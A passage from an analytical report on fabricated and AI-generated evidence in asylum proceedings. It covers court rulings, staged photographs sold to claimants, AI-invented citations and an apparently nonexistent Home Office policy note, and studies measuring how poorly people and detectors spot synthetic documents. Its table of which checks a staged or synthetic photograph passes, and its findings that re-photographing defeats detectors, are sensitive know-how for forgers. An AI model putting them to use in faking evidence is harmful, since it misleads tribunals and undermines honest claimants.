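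The Board held that a judge needs no forensic analysis if a document has "obvious defects or readily identifiable hallmarks of fraud" and the claimant has a chance to explain them. The man said he had been unaware of the defects. His lawyer argued that Nigerians commonly call their country "Nageia", but the Board did not accept that a colloquial name would appear on an official notice. If the defects are not obvious, the judge may require the government to obtain forensic analysis or expert testimony.

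The Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for less immigration, used the case in *BIA Decision Highlights Difficulty in Identifying Asylum Fraud* to criticise federal courts that had dismissed immigration judges' doubts about documents as speculation. The criticism has merit for this flier, because readers of the decision can check the spelling of Nigeria and look up when the commissioner took office. But readers of the Ninth Circuit's ruling can't check whether the turban on the card looks flat, and two people holding the card might disagree.

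### Findings that did not survive

Appeals courts have overturned several forgery findings that rested on a judge's impression, some of which the Board listed in *O-M-O-*. In *Kumar v. Gonzales* (2006), an immigration judge had found a death certificate fraudulent after comparing its handwriting with that on an asylum application. The Ninth Circuit called this an "uninformed visual comparison". In *Lin v. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit accepted that a judge may use his own expertise, but only if he explains it and applies "objective criteria particularized to the document". A remark about a turban's depth is specific to one document, but it is hard to call objective without other cards for comparison.

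In *Wang v. INS*, an older case involving a Chinese claimant, the Ninth Circuit held that a judge may not disbelieve claimants merely because they did not authenticate their documents. That rule would have helped Helen, the Eritrean girl whose school report the Dutch office could not judge.

The Ninth Circuit also asks what the claimant knew. In *Yeimane-Berhe v. Ashcroft* (2004), a government laboratory had found that the "rubber stamp" on a medical certificate was carefully drawn by hand. The court held that one fraudulent document cannot be the sole basis for disbelief unless something indicates that the claimant knew, or should have known, that it was fraudulent. The Ninth Circuit (2016) applied this rule to overturn a finding against Jinhua Han, a Chinese woman. Other courts have been less receptive. The Department of Justice's brief in *Sy v. Gonzales* describes a Mauritanian who argued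 that nobody had shown he knew his papers were counterfeit. The Sixth Circuit rejected the argument, but his testimony also contained many inconsistencies.

The judges in Singh's case did not mention the knowledge rule. They might have said that a man should recognise an altered portrait of himself, which is plausible if the alteration really was flagrant. They also did not mention *Alam v. Garland*, the 2021 decision in which the full court stopped upholding an adverse credibility finding whenever one of the judge's reasons was sound. Under *Alam*, judges must assess all the circumstances, and no set number of inconsistencies decides a case. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) sent back the claim of a man named Fagoaga for this reason. A "significant discrepancy" about which gang had attacked him remained, but the Board had to decide whether its valid reasons were enough without the invalid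 ones.

Five months after Singh lost in the Ninth Circuit, the same court explained in *Ani v. Bondi* (2025), a precedent, when one lie can still defeat a claim. The claimant was a Nigerian separatist whose account of persecution the immigration judge had found largely consistent and believable. A Nigerian newspaper had named him as someone who escaped arrest. But he had earlier paid a woman up to $6,000 for a sham marriage, admitted it in a signed statement, and then denied it in court. The judges held that the old maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" still applies after the REAL ID Act and *Alam*. A deliberate lie to immigration authorities can justify disbelieving everything else, and is difficult for a claimant to overcome.

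*Ani* is harsh, since buying a marriage is weak evidence of what the Nigerian police did in 2004. But the ruling at least concerns a conscious lie. It does not justify treating just as harshly someone who may have filed a bad document in good faith.

Judges also misread documents that may be genuine. In the Fifth Circuit's *Eqbal v. Blanche* (2026), a former bodyguard to Afghan leaders had no lawyer at his hearing. An interpreter had converted the Afghan year 1372 (1993) to 1972, before the man was born. The immigration judge disbelieved him largely because of his work history and never discussed his photographs with the Afghan president and vice president. The judge either overlooked the Taliban's warrants for his arrest or discounted them, partly because of the translation dates. The translator had written the dates with the day first, and they posed no problem when read that way. The Fifth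 Circuit ordered a new decision in August 2026.

### Do people with true claims forge papers?

The Board's premise in *O-D-*, that people with true claims do not usually forge documents, could be correct and still prove less than the Board thought. In an invented example, 5 of every 100 claimants with true stories file a forged document, as do 20 of every 100 with false ones. The premise holds, since 95% of those with true stories don't forge, and a forged document has a likelihood ratio of 5 divided by 20, or one quarter. If the judge would otherwise think a claimant 80% likely to be truthful, at odds of 4 to 1, the forgery lowers that to 50%, which seriously damages the claim but does not prove the story false.

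A judge's rejection of a card by eye is weaker evidence against a claimant than certain knowledge that the card is forged. Suppose every claimant in the example files one card, and the judge spots half of the forged cards but also rejects one genuine card in 20. The judge will reject about 7 cards from the 100 truthful claimants and 14 from the 100 others, a ratio of about one half. A rejection therefore lowers the probability that a claimant is truthful from 80% to only about 67%. About two thirds of the truthful claimants whose cards are rejected filed genuine ones.

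Nobody has real figures of this kind, so the evidence on the premise consists of individual cases, some of which support it. People who invent their persecution cannot have genuine proof of it, so those who want documents must fabricate them. *Ani* describes Harminder Singh, who admitted that his first asylum application was fiction and then offered a different story.

Other cases show why a forged paper may accompany a true account. The Board accepts that people use false papers to escape, but it treats a false paper filed later in an American court differently, because by then the claimant is safe. Yet the smuggler who supplied the passport may also have supplied the identity card, and the claimant may not know that either is false. Relatives also send papers. In *Aragaw v. Ashcroft* (2005), the judge said the events the claimant described would certainly support an asylum claim, but the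 claim failed because of a suspect card from the All Amhara People's Organization and the attempts to explain it, including an apparently fraudulent letter from the claimant's sister.

American demands for corroboration add to the honest claimant's motive to forge, and Rosenberg also pointed to trauma and to cultural and language barriers.

A forged document is a fair reason to doubt a claim, and a stronger one if the claimant knew about the forgery and cannot explain it, but it is a poor reason to stop considering the claim. Under the British rules from Tanveer Ahmed's case, a flat-looking turban, without expert evidence, would have been weak proof of forgery. The judge could have disregarded Singh's card as unreliable, but would still have had to decide whether the events Singh described had happened. Singh might have lost anyway, as Ahmed did, and British judges do hold lies against claimants.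 But the judge would have had to give reasons for rejecting the account itself.

### When every photograph is altered

The word "altered" made more sense when altering a photograph took deliberate effort. A modern phone usually merges several exposures into one picture, reduces noise and sharpens edges. In portrait mode it estimates which parts of the scene belong to the person and blurs the rest, often making mistakes around hair, glasses and headwear. Some phones smooth skin unless the owner turns the feature off. A print shop may then replace the background with a plain one. As a result, a genuine photograph can have a flat patch or an oddly sharp edge.

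The Ninth Circuit has already counted a crop as an alteration, in *Zheng v. Garland* (2023). A Chinese Christian had filed a cropped church photograph along with the original. He said his mother had removed other people from it because the church needed a picture of him alone. Two of the three judges upheld the adverse credibility finding, mainly because he had noticed the change at least two months before the hearing and did not mention it until the government's lawyer asked. Judge Nguyen dissented, pointing out that the two pictures were side by side in the file and that the original was better evidence for him because it showed him with other churchgoers.

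A software change to a picture therefore matters only if it affects what the picture is supposed to prove. For a party card, the points to prove are that the face belongs to the claimant and that the party issued the card.

Visible flaws in a picture are losing their value as a sign of forgery, just as mistakes in a warrant's text are. Suppose an odd edge once appeared on 30% of forged portraits and 3% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of forgery. If image generators cut the rate among forgeries to 5% and phones raise the rate among genuine portraits to 10%, the ratio falls to one half, and an odd edge becomes slight evidence that the portrait is genuine. These figures are invented, but both changes lower the ratio.

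The evidence against the Oyo State letter is more durable because it did not depend on how the letter looked. For a similar check in Singh's case, the judge could have asked for the original card, the photographer's file, a membership number, or a statement from a party official whom the court could contact, although some of these might have been impossible to get.

### What American agencies have said about AI

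The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Department of Justice, runs the immigration courts. Its memorandum of 8 August 2025 neither banned generative AI nor required anyone to disclose its use, though individual judges may set their own rules for filings (EOIR, 2025). It dealt mostly with lawyers who cite court decisions that a chatbot invented. Judges who suspect "inappropriate use" should report it to the agency's discipline programme and, where appropriate, its anti-fraud programme. The memorandum contains no method for deciding whether a photograph or letter is synthetic, and no standard of proof for such a finding.

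EOIR noted that the Board might set rules in a published decision. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *BIA and AG Precedents Since January 2025* (2026) lists such decisions up to 6 November 2026. Of the 98 most recent, all from 2026, only *Matter of Sethi* has a summary that mentions AI, and that case concerns a lawyer whose brief contained AI hallucinations. *O-M-O-*, decided the year before ChatGPT appeared, therefore remains the Board's main guidance on spotting a fake by eye.

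Several of the Board's 2026 decisions make it harder for judges to find claimants credible. In *Matter of T-D-E-*, the Board held that a judge may not find someone credible solely because he candidly admitted earlier lies. A claimant who discovers a problem with a document should still disclose it at once, since Zheng lost partly because he did not volunteer what he knew, but disclosure may not make him much more credible.

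The government is also pursuing immigration lawyers. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs ICE attorneys to pursue asylum-fraud cases* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security told its own lawyers in May to enforce anti-fraud law more aggressively. In June and July it announced proposed fines of more than $250,000 and $470,584 against two immigration lawyers, alleging that they had filed nearly identical declarations for many clients. Similar declarations can also come from a lawyer's template or from clients who suffered similar persecution.

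The department's software looks for the same pattern. Browning (2025) describes "Asylum Text Analytics" in *The Automation of Deportation?* as a tool that scans the written narratives in asylum applications for shared language, and warns that such systems may discriminate against people with limited English. Honest claimants who use the same translation program may produce the repeated phrases the software looks for, while a fraudster can use a language model to avoid them.

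## Fabrication found so far in Britain and Canada

The fabrications that have come to light in British refugee cases mostly involved photographs, letters on headed paper and people willing to vouch for strangers, although a fraudster can also use a language model to vary the wording of a claim. The AI text that judges have noticed in refugee files has come largely from lawyers, and one judge suspected that some came from the Home Office.

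### The London arrests

In early October 2026, Home Office officers arrested two people in London on suspicion of fraud and immigration offences, and a third on suspicion of being in the country illegally. According to bdnews24.com's *UK arrests three over alleged scheme helping Bangladeshis fake gay asylum claims* (2026), which summarises BBC reporting, investigators believe the suspects helped dozens of Bangladeshi men to claim asylum by pretending to be gay. They allegedly charged up to £4,500 for false letters, certificates and staged photographs. Bangladeshi law punishes gay sex, so a man can have a strong claim if officials believe he is gay.

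The officers also seized phones, jewellery and thousands of pounds in cash, as Wetherill (2026) reports in *Arrests made in Home Office raid on fake gay asylum evidence group*. Chris Foster, who leads criminal investigations for the Home Office in the region, linked the false claims to Apanjon, an LGBT organisation for Bangladeshis in Whitechapel, east London. The Home Office is reviewing more than 100 related claims. No court had tested these accusations when the arrests were reported, and some of the men under review may be gay.

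In a caption in Eastern Eye's *Migrants Charged Thousands for Fake Evidence in Asylum Claims* (2026), the Home Office adds that the group often vouched for men who said they were gay only after officials had refused their political claims. One would expect this timing from a man who invented a second claim after losing the first, but a gay man from a country that punishes gay sex may also have been too frightened or ashamed to tell the first official he met.

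In May 2026, after an undercover BBC investigation in April, the Home Office arrested a woman suspected of giving illegal immigration advice and a man suspected of fraud, according to PinkNews' *Two arrests made after asylum seekers told to 'pretend to be gay'* (2026). Haider (2026), on the Refugee Law Initiative's blog, describes how advisers told migrants which clubs to visit for photographs, how to prepare a script about a relationship and what to say in interviews. Their customers were people whose visas were about to expire, and the evidence on offer included medical papers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *'Sham lawyers' in sights of British home secretary* (2026). A reporter filmed secretly at an event for LGBT asylum seekers, where many attendees said they were not gay.

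Fabricated evidence was already on sale at similar prices. *Three arrested in fake immigration law firm raid* (2024), a government news story, describes an advice firm in Greater Manchester whose owners allegedly supplied fake documents for asylum claims and charged more than £3,000 per client.

Haider blames the way officials assess claims based on sexual orientation more than claimants' dishonesty. This criticism has some merit. No official document proves sexual orientation, so officials look for outward signs such as nights out, group membership and a partner, which anyone can acquire for a fee. But if officials ignored these signs, they would have little to rely on except the interview, and the advisers were selling scripts for that too.

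### What a staged photograph gets past

Suppose two men who have just met put their arms around each other in a bar while a third takes a picture. The photograph accurately records that evening, and nobody has forged it. It is false only about what it is supposed to prove, like a birth certificate that a clerk sells with untrue contents.

Most technical checks therefore favour the seller. A letter from a community group can also have a real letterhead and signature, and if the signatory is part of the scheme, they will tell any official who telephones that the letter is genuine.

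| Check | Staged photograph | Synthetic photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for traces of AI | Finds nothing, since a camera made the picture | May catch it |
| Signed record from the camera | Confirms that a camera took the picture | Missing, unless somebody photographed a screen |
| Upload date in a Facebook archive | Correct | Correct |
| Asking the people in the picture | They confirm it, if they were in on it | There may be nobody to ask |
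| Questioning them separately about the evening | Their answers may differ | Their answers may differ, if they exist |
| Comparing it with other claimants' files | The same sofa, bar or faces may recur | Every picture can be different |

The last row suggests that a fraudster who switched to AI would save money and also avoid the pattern left when dozens of clients pose in the same few places. This affects how much any such picture is worth as evidence. But AI cannot supply a man who will come to a hearing and say he was the claimant's boyfriend.

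Britain's Upper Tribunal dealt with such pictures in *UI-2026-002345* (2026), an appeal decided two months before the arrests. A Bangladeshi man known as MHK had first claimed asylum as a supporter of a political party, the BNP, and said there were warrants for his arrest. By his hearing he had dropped this claim and relied on being gay. He filed photographs and called two witnesses, a man who said the two had been in a casual relationship and a woman who described MHK's attendance at Apanjon. The first judge found that MHK had staged the photographs, and dismissed the appeal. Nothing in the decision connects MHK with anyone who sold evidence.

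The Upper Tribunal's decision describes nothing in the photographs themselves that gave them away. The doubts came from elsewhere:

- MHK dated the relationship from December 2023 to June or July 2024, while the other man said it lasted for the whole of 2024.
- MHK said his father had a heart attack after learning that he was gay, which the other man did not mention.
- He said he lived openly and had an Instagram account, but he filed nothing from it.
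- He said he had deleted his account on Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, and he made no effort to show that he had ever had one.
- He had no records or photographs of Apanjon's meetings.
- The judge considered his abandoned political claim fraudulent.

Nobody asked MHK how he came to have the photographs. His lawyer argued that the finding was therefore speculation, and that the judge had criticised MHK both for having too few pictures and for the ones he had. The Upper Tribunal replied that a judge need not accept photographs "at face value" and may apply common sense. MHK knew that his sexuality was in dispute, and the photographs were only one reason among several. The tribunal accepted that fairness sometimes requires a judge to raise a particular concern about a photograph with the claimant, but found that it did not in this case.

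The outcome may well be right, since several weak points together can outweigh a claimant's evidence, but some of these points are very weak. Two people may remember the end of a casual affair differently, and a man who fears his relatives has reason to delete a dating app, just as a frightened activist has reason to delete a Facebook account. The judge also seems to have doubted the photographs because he already doubted MHK, as QC's judge did with the Chinese arrest warrant. Asking each man separately who held the camera, what the men did next and who else was there would have taken a few minutes, and such questions are the best test of a staged picture. The American rule from *O-M-O-* would have given MHK a chance to explain, but British judges have more discretion.

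### A chatbot's sentence in a witness letter

The clearest trace of AI in a claimant's evidence in Britain turned up at a First-tier Tribunal hearing that led to a decision on 5 October 2026. In *AA v SOSHD*, Lee (2026) quotes the relevant passages. AA had filed a letter from a witness, YR, who said the two had been politically active together in Egypt. The letter certified that AA belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement banned in Egypt, and described him as one of its distinguished members.

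When the judge asked how he had produced the letter, YR said he had written it with someone's help and his daughter had translated it into English. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to turn the text into a formal affidavit or make the wording more neutral ("let me know and I can adjust it"). Chatbots often end their answers with offers like this. The judge asked about ChatGPT, and YR said he had written the letter himself in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it, and that his daughter had then compared the two versions.

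The judge found it unfortunate that AA's solicitors had filed the letter and left the tribunal to notice the sentence. The Home Office's representative objected that YR's evidence about AA's political involvement went further than AA's own, an objection that would apply equally to a handwritten letter. He did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because of the translation.

If YR's explanation is true, the letter is not synthetic evidence, because a faithful translation changes only the language. The stray sentence doesn't settle the question, since a chatbot might make the same offer after translating a letter or inventing one. YR's explanation changed slightly, from a daughter translating the letter to a daughter checking it, but people do simplify such things. The Arabic text would be worth requesting, though a chatbot can write Arabic too. YR was more useful as evidence than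 the letter in either language, because he was at the hearing and could answer questions about what he and AA had done in Egypt.

The judge noticed the use of AI only because somebody forgot to delete a line. A fraudster who proofreads the letter would not make this mistake, so the people most likely to be caught this way are careless, and many of them will be honest witnesses writing in a foreign language.

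### A policy note that nobody could find

The strongest suspicion of AI fabrication by a British judge so far concerns evidence used against a claimant. A Moroccan woman who had fled with her child said that her family had forced her to marry as a child, that her husband had raped and abused her for years, and that he was a powerful convicted criminal who would kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused her claim. To show that Morocco could protect her, its letter cited a Country Policy and Information Note of July 2021, one of a series the Home Office publishes on conditions in particular countries.

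In July 2026 the legal news site The Law Platform, drawing on a report in *The Guardian*, wrote that a judge of the Upper Tribunal had looked for the note and concluded that it appeared never to have existed. It was not in the public records, and the Home Office's own country information team could not confirm it. The judge wrote that the references to it "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", which would be "an extremely serious failing", and compared relying on the note to relying on "bogus evidence".

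The Home Office later produced an unpublished internal note on Morocco. It contained no finding that women at risk of domestic violence or forced marriage could generally live safely there. It recorded that child marriage was widespread and that Moroccan law did not explicitly make marital rape a crime. An official might conceivably have confused the two kinds of note by ordinary mistake, but that would not explain the letter's main point. The Home Office's public response did not address the judge's remarks about AI, and the woman's appeal was still open.

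Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, describes two tools that Home Office officials use, both built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. One answers questions about country policy and has been available to all officials since July 2025. The other summarises interview transcripts and has been available to all caseworkers since April 2026. In the Home Office's pilot of the summarising tool, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Claimants are not told that officials use the tools.

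Open Rights Group campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, but it took its figures from ministers' answers, freedom of information requests and the government's evaluation. The figures show that a system capable of inventing a policy note was in routine use with little checking, but not that either tool wrote the Morocco letter. The judge inferred from the text that AI had been used, and nobody has publicly identified a program.

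This fabrication was discovered because policy notes belong to a published series, and the team that writes them can say whether a particular note exists. Even so, it took an appeal to the Upper Tribunal to find the error, and a claimant without a good lawyer might never have looked for the note. Claimants rarely have a comparable way to check an arrest warrant.

### Canada's phantom quotation

In Canada, an adjudicator relied on an invented court ruling to remove a man's refugee status. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes the case, *Horvath v. Canada*, which the Federal Court decided on 3 November 2026. The man, a former police officer from Hungary, had received refugee protection in 2016. In 2024 the Refugee Protection Division, which decides refugee claims in Canada, took it away after learning that he had been convicted in Hungary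 of harassing his former partner. He said he had not known of the conviction and that his old police force had invented the charges in retaliation.

The Refugee Convention excludes people who committed "a serious non-political crime" before they were admitted as refugees, so the case depended on whether harassment is serious enough. The Division quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it was. Judge Angus Grant found that the quotation appeared nowhere in his court's rulings. He said he would not have minded a missing reference or an accurate paraphrase, but this was a direct quotation on the decisive question from what seemed to be a "phantom" case. He sent the case back for a new decision and said it was "completely unclear" how the citation had come about.

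A plausible quotation from a ruling that does not exist is a typical language model error, and chatbots were in wide use by 2024. But the man's lawyer, who had good reason to embarrass the Division, told Mach that he did not believe AI was involved. He thought the adjudicator had misread a large pile of case law that the government had supplied. The Immigration and Refugee Board, to which the Division belongs, says it directs its members not to use AI when deciding cases. Neither statement proves how the quotation arose, but careless people misquoted rulings long before chatbots existed. The same caution applies to the "hallmarks" in the Morocco letter and would apply to any that a judge found in a claimant's papers.

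Canadian adjudicators have also been too quick to call a claimant's evidence fraudulent. *Federal Court criticizes refugee division's finding that Ethiopian lawyer's letter is fraudulent*, in Canadian Lawyer, describes a case in which the refugee division held that a lawyer's letter was a fraud. The division added that even a genuine letter would have carried little weight, because the lawyer's belief that the claimant's brothers were innocent came from "biased" relatives. It declared the claim "manifestly unfounded" and without credible basis, so the claimant could not appeal to the Refugee Appeal Division and nothing automatically stopped his removal while he went to court. The Federal Court had serious concerns about this reasoning and ordered another member to decide the case. If an adjudicator wrongly decided that an honest claimant's letter came from a chatbot, the claimant could lose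 the same protections.

### Why the known cases are so few

British judges have caught lawyers using AI far more often than they have caught claimants. In the Upper Tribunal's decision UKUT 00305 (2025), a barrister had cited a nonexistent decision produced by ChatGPT. Lawyers kept putting false citations before the tribunal, so it returned to the subject in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* ("UK" stands for the claimant's initials). By late October 2026, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which does not count claimants' evidence, had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases across all British courts and tribunals.

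As of early December 2026, no widely reported decision in Britain or Canada appears to have found that a generative model made a claimant's document, photograph or recording. No such ruling from another country seems to have attracted notice either, though one could easily exist in an unpublished file. The American judge who rejected Gurdev Singh's party card called the photograph digitally altered, which could be done with any editing software. *AA* concerned a translation that nobody contested.

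The difference between 100 and zero is due more to how easily fabrications can be checked than to how honest lawyers and claimants are. Anyone can search a legal database and find within a minute that a cited case does not exist, but nobody can check a letter from a party official in Cairo that way. Even if lawyers and claimants used AI to fabricate equally often, lawyers would still account for nearly all the known fabrications.

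Several other things keep the count low. A synthetic letter that convinces the Home Office helps its owner win protection, and officials do not publish their reasons for granting it. The rule from Tanveer Ahmed's case lets a judge who distrusts a document call it unreliable without deciding who or what made it. Most of these findings are in First-tier Tribunal decisions, few of which have traditionally been available to the public. The Upper Tribunal publishes more of its decisions but looks for legal errors, as it did with MHK's photographs.

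A year with no public cases of AI fabrication could still have had many fakes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose claimants file 1,000 synthetic items in a year. Decision-makers distrust 100 of them but attribute only 5 to AI, and one in ten of those attributions becomes public. That averages half a public case a year, and about 61% of years would have none. At the same rates, 10,000 synthetic items would produce an average of five public cases a year, and less than 1% of years would have none. On these assumptions, a count of zero is strong evidence against 10,000 fakes a year but only weak evidence against 1,000. If decision-makers named AI a tenth as often, most years would have no public cases even with 10,000 fakes.

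The count would also be unreliable if it rose, because judges who started naming AI in their decisions would catch some fabrications but mislabel some honest evidence, such as letters that a witness had put through a translation program.

The London investigation may produce better figures than any search of published rulings. If messages on the seized phones show who paid for photographs, the Home Office can look up how those claims ended. It would then know how often officials and judges had believed staged evidence, which nobody can learn from ordinary files. The phones might also show whether the alleged sellers had started using image generators. The figures would cover only one alleged network, and sellers whom nobody has reported or secretly filmed may be better at deceiving officials.

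## Experiments on telling AI-made documents from real ones

Nobody knows which warrants in refugee files are synthetic, so nobody can count how many officials have believed. Researchers avoid this problem by making fakes themselves and mixing them with real items. In the test whose materials were closest to what refugee claimants file, software and people both missed many of the fakes, and the people also rejected about a third of the genuine images.

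### Six hundred imitations

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SYNCRED-BENCH*, used OpenAI's image generator GPT Image 2 to make 600 images in formats that people tend to trust. They made 100 in each of six categories: news pages and broadcasts, official notices, screenshots of websites and chats, certificates and receipts, charts, and exam or admission papers. About half are in English and half in Chinese. Three quarters also imitate the way a document reaches the viewer, for instance as a scan, a fax or a phone photograph of a page. Five of the researchers checked the images and threw out those with unreadable text or obvious signs of generation, as a careful forger would.

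A detector (software that estimates whether AI made an item) could catch every fake by labeling everything fake, so the experiment also included 450 real images in the same formats. The team measured the hit rate, which is the share of synthetic images that a person or program flags as AI-made, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real images flagged by mistake.

The team tested 15 general AI models that can read images, three commercial detectors and three free ones. Twenty university students also judged a sample of 100 synthetic and 100 real images, with five students looking at each image.

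| Who or what judged the images | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hive AI (commercial detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (general model) | 69.5% | 4–5% |
| Sightengine (commercial detector) | 54.6% | 5.6% |
| AI or Not (commercial detector) | 53.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Average of the 15 general models | 31.2% | 17.1% |
| AI-vs-Real (free detector) | 78.7% | 69.1% |
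| Students judging alone | 60.2% | 35.8% |
| Majority of five students | 63.0% | 27.0% |

The free detector AI-vs-Real caught a larger share of the fakes than any other detector in the test, but it is useless because it also flagged more than two thirds of the real images. To compare systems fairly, the researchers measured the share of fakes each one caught while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of real images. The commercial detectors averaged 57.6% on this measure, the general models 10.5% and the free detectors less than 5%.

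The general models also had to explain their verdicts. When they mistook a fake for a real image, 66.1% of the explanations cited its orderly layout and 61.1% its resemblance to a normal screen or screenshot. These explanations may not reveal what drove a verdict, but they suggest that the models treated an official look as evidence of an official source. For the commercial general models, making a fake look like a phone photograph of paper lowered the hit rate by 6.5 points compared with a clean digital version, and making it look like a photograph of a screen lowered it by 11.1 points. A fax-like appearance raised it by 9.4 points.

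SynCred-Bench contains nothing in Farsi, Arabic or Pashto, and no warrants, court files or private letters, so its results may not apply to a photographed summons from Tehran. All the fakes came from one generator. The real images came from web searches, and the team edited some of them by hand to look like faxes or cropped pages. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a detector would flag a genuine foreign document that a relative photographed on an old phone, which is the most important number for honest claimants.

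The labels also record only whether AI made an image, not whether its contents are true. A claimant who used an AI tool to sharpen a blurred picture of a real summons might get a correct "AI-made" verdict even though the document's contents are true.

### How well people do

People had similar trouble with photographs of ordinary objects. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people file in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They made 1,200 synthetic counterparts with six generators. When 136 untrained adults gave a definite verdict, they were right 64.8% of the time. They spotted 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes from the two strongest generators, no better than chance.

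Participants did worst on genuine receipts, wrongly rejecting 51.3% of them. They cited creases, warped paper and badly aligned print, all of which are normal on a cheaply printed receipt kept in a pocket. A warrant that a claimant folded and carried across several borders will have the same marks. Judges who read such marks as signs of forgery would repeat the mistake that Gurdev Singh's judge may have made about his flat-looking turban. Slower answers were also less accurate, at 61% correct for the slowest fifth against 72% for the quickest, presumably because people hesitate over hard images.

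AI-generated faces are easier to detect, at least for young adults. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report that 1,667 adults judged 85% of portraits correctly. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties, an age group that includes few judges, to about 66% among people in their sixties. The fake portraits came from generators available in July 2025, so the same people would probably do worse on portraits from today's generators.

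There is less evidence on voices and letters. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most of whom were guessing when they judged images, audio and text. It also cites research showing that readers take first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. A letter from a claimant's sister would contain both, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

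Software may be better than people at detecting AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading AI models can tell from a single text whether a human wrote it. But this often doesn't show whether a letter in a refugee file is genuine, because an honest witness may have used AI only to translate it, as AA's witness said he did.

Experience with documents did not help much in the one small study of professionals, *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026). Ren, Shen and colleagues took 47 genuine bank statements, pay slips and tax forms, with their owner's consent, and had AI agents change the names, addresses and account numbers to those of three invented people. Three experienced loan reviewers then examined the files without knowing about the changes.

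Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) contained a concern that pointed to the actual forgery. All 14 were about mismatched numbers, such as two versions of an account number in one statement. The editing tool had produced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers had knowingly left them in. The reviewers found nothing wrong in the 31 files where the numbers agreed. When they complained about how a page looked, they pointed to features that the genuine original also had, such as shaded bands.

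The study's three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30, cannot represent a profession. The study included no genuine files, so it could not measure how often reviewers mistake real documents for fakes. The researchers' company also sells fraud detection. But the result agrees with the British cases, where much of the doubt about documents came from inconsistent details, which a careful forger can now avoid. None of these experiments tested specialists like the Dutch examiners.

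### How well software does

By July 2026, the best general models had overtaken young adults at recognising AI portraits. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also misclassified 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-made. A month earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 had misclassified about two thirds of the real photographs. The four general models that Tan and colleagues tested made the opposite error. They never misclassified a real photograph, but missed more than half of the synthetic ones and 94% of those from the strongest generator.

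An official who switches from one model to another could therefore go from accepting nearly every photograph as genuine to suspecting one genuine photograph in five. When Kim and colleagues repeated their test six times with different labelled examples at the start, even a single model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, on average. Some of these changes came from the model's own random variation.

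Detectors have more trouble spotting AI-made documents than AI-made images of ordinary scenes. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects, and made synthetic versions of both with the same generators. With every detector set to wrongly flag 5% of real images, the two strongest caught 65% and 73% of the synthetic scenes but only 51% and 59% of the synthetic documents. The traces of generation cluster around dense text, so blank areas of paper give a detector little evidence.

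Their larger test used about 27,000 synthetic documents. The best existing detector was right 70.2% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A detector that the team trained on documents and applied to the part of the page with the most text reached 85.3%. All the detectors did poorly on electronic documents in which an AI tool had changed a few words. With one such tool, none did noticeably better than guessing.

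Other tests of AI-made receipts, tables and screenshots were just as uneven. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TextRich*, found that four of five detectors caught between 8% and 17% of the images GPT Image 2 made. The fifth caught 81% and wrongly flagged about 3% of real images, but it was highly sensitive to the compression apps apply when saving or sending a picture. Newer detectors can catch up with a particular generator. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.8% accuracy on images from GPT Image 2, although its test was not limited to documents.

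A picture in a refugee file has often been through several phones before a lawyer prints it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, imitated this with 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic pictures, mostly of news events and everyday life. They sent each picture through messaging and social media apps two to six times. They also printed the pictures or displayed them on a screen, then scanned or photographed the result. The best of 17 detectors caught 93.5% of the synthetic pictures in their original form, 92.8% after they had been through the apps, and 64.3% after they had been re-photographed or scanned. Another leading detector fell from 90.6% to almost zero.

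Several of the best detectors became slightly less likely to flag real pictures after this treatment. Re-photographing therefore seems more likely to hide fakes than to get real pictures flagged, which is somewhat reassuring for honest claimants with poor copies. But it also means that a result of "no sign of AI" is weak evidence that a photograph of a printout is genuine.

Later detectors handle compression better. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes one that stayed about 90% accurate under heavy compression, while the accuracy of older ones fell to between 65% and 75%. Re-photographed images are still difficult to classify. When *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) repeated the test on Li's pictures, the accuracy of specialised detectors fell sharply, and the best system, built on a general vision model, was about 72% accurate.

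Combining detectors helps more against false alarms than against missed fakes. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested three free detectors on 2,000 AI images and 2,000 real photographs. When any one detector's flag was enough, they caught 95.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 20.7% of the real photographs. When two had to agree, the figures fell to 69.5% and 1.7%. The real photographs dated from 2004 to 2014, before phones routinely merged and smoothed their pictures, so false alarms may be more common on recent photographs.

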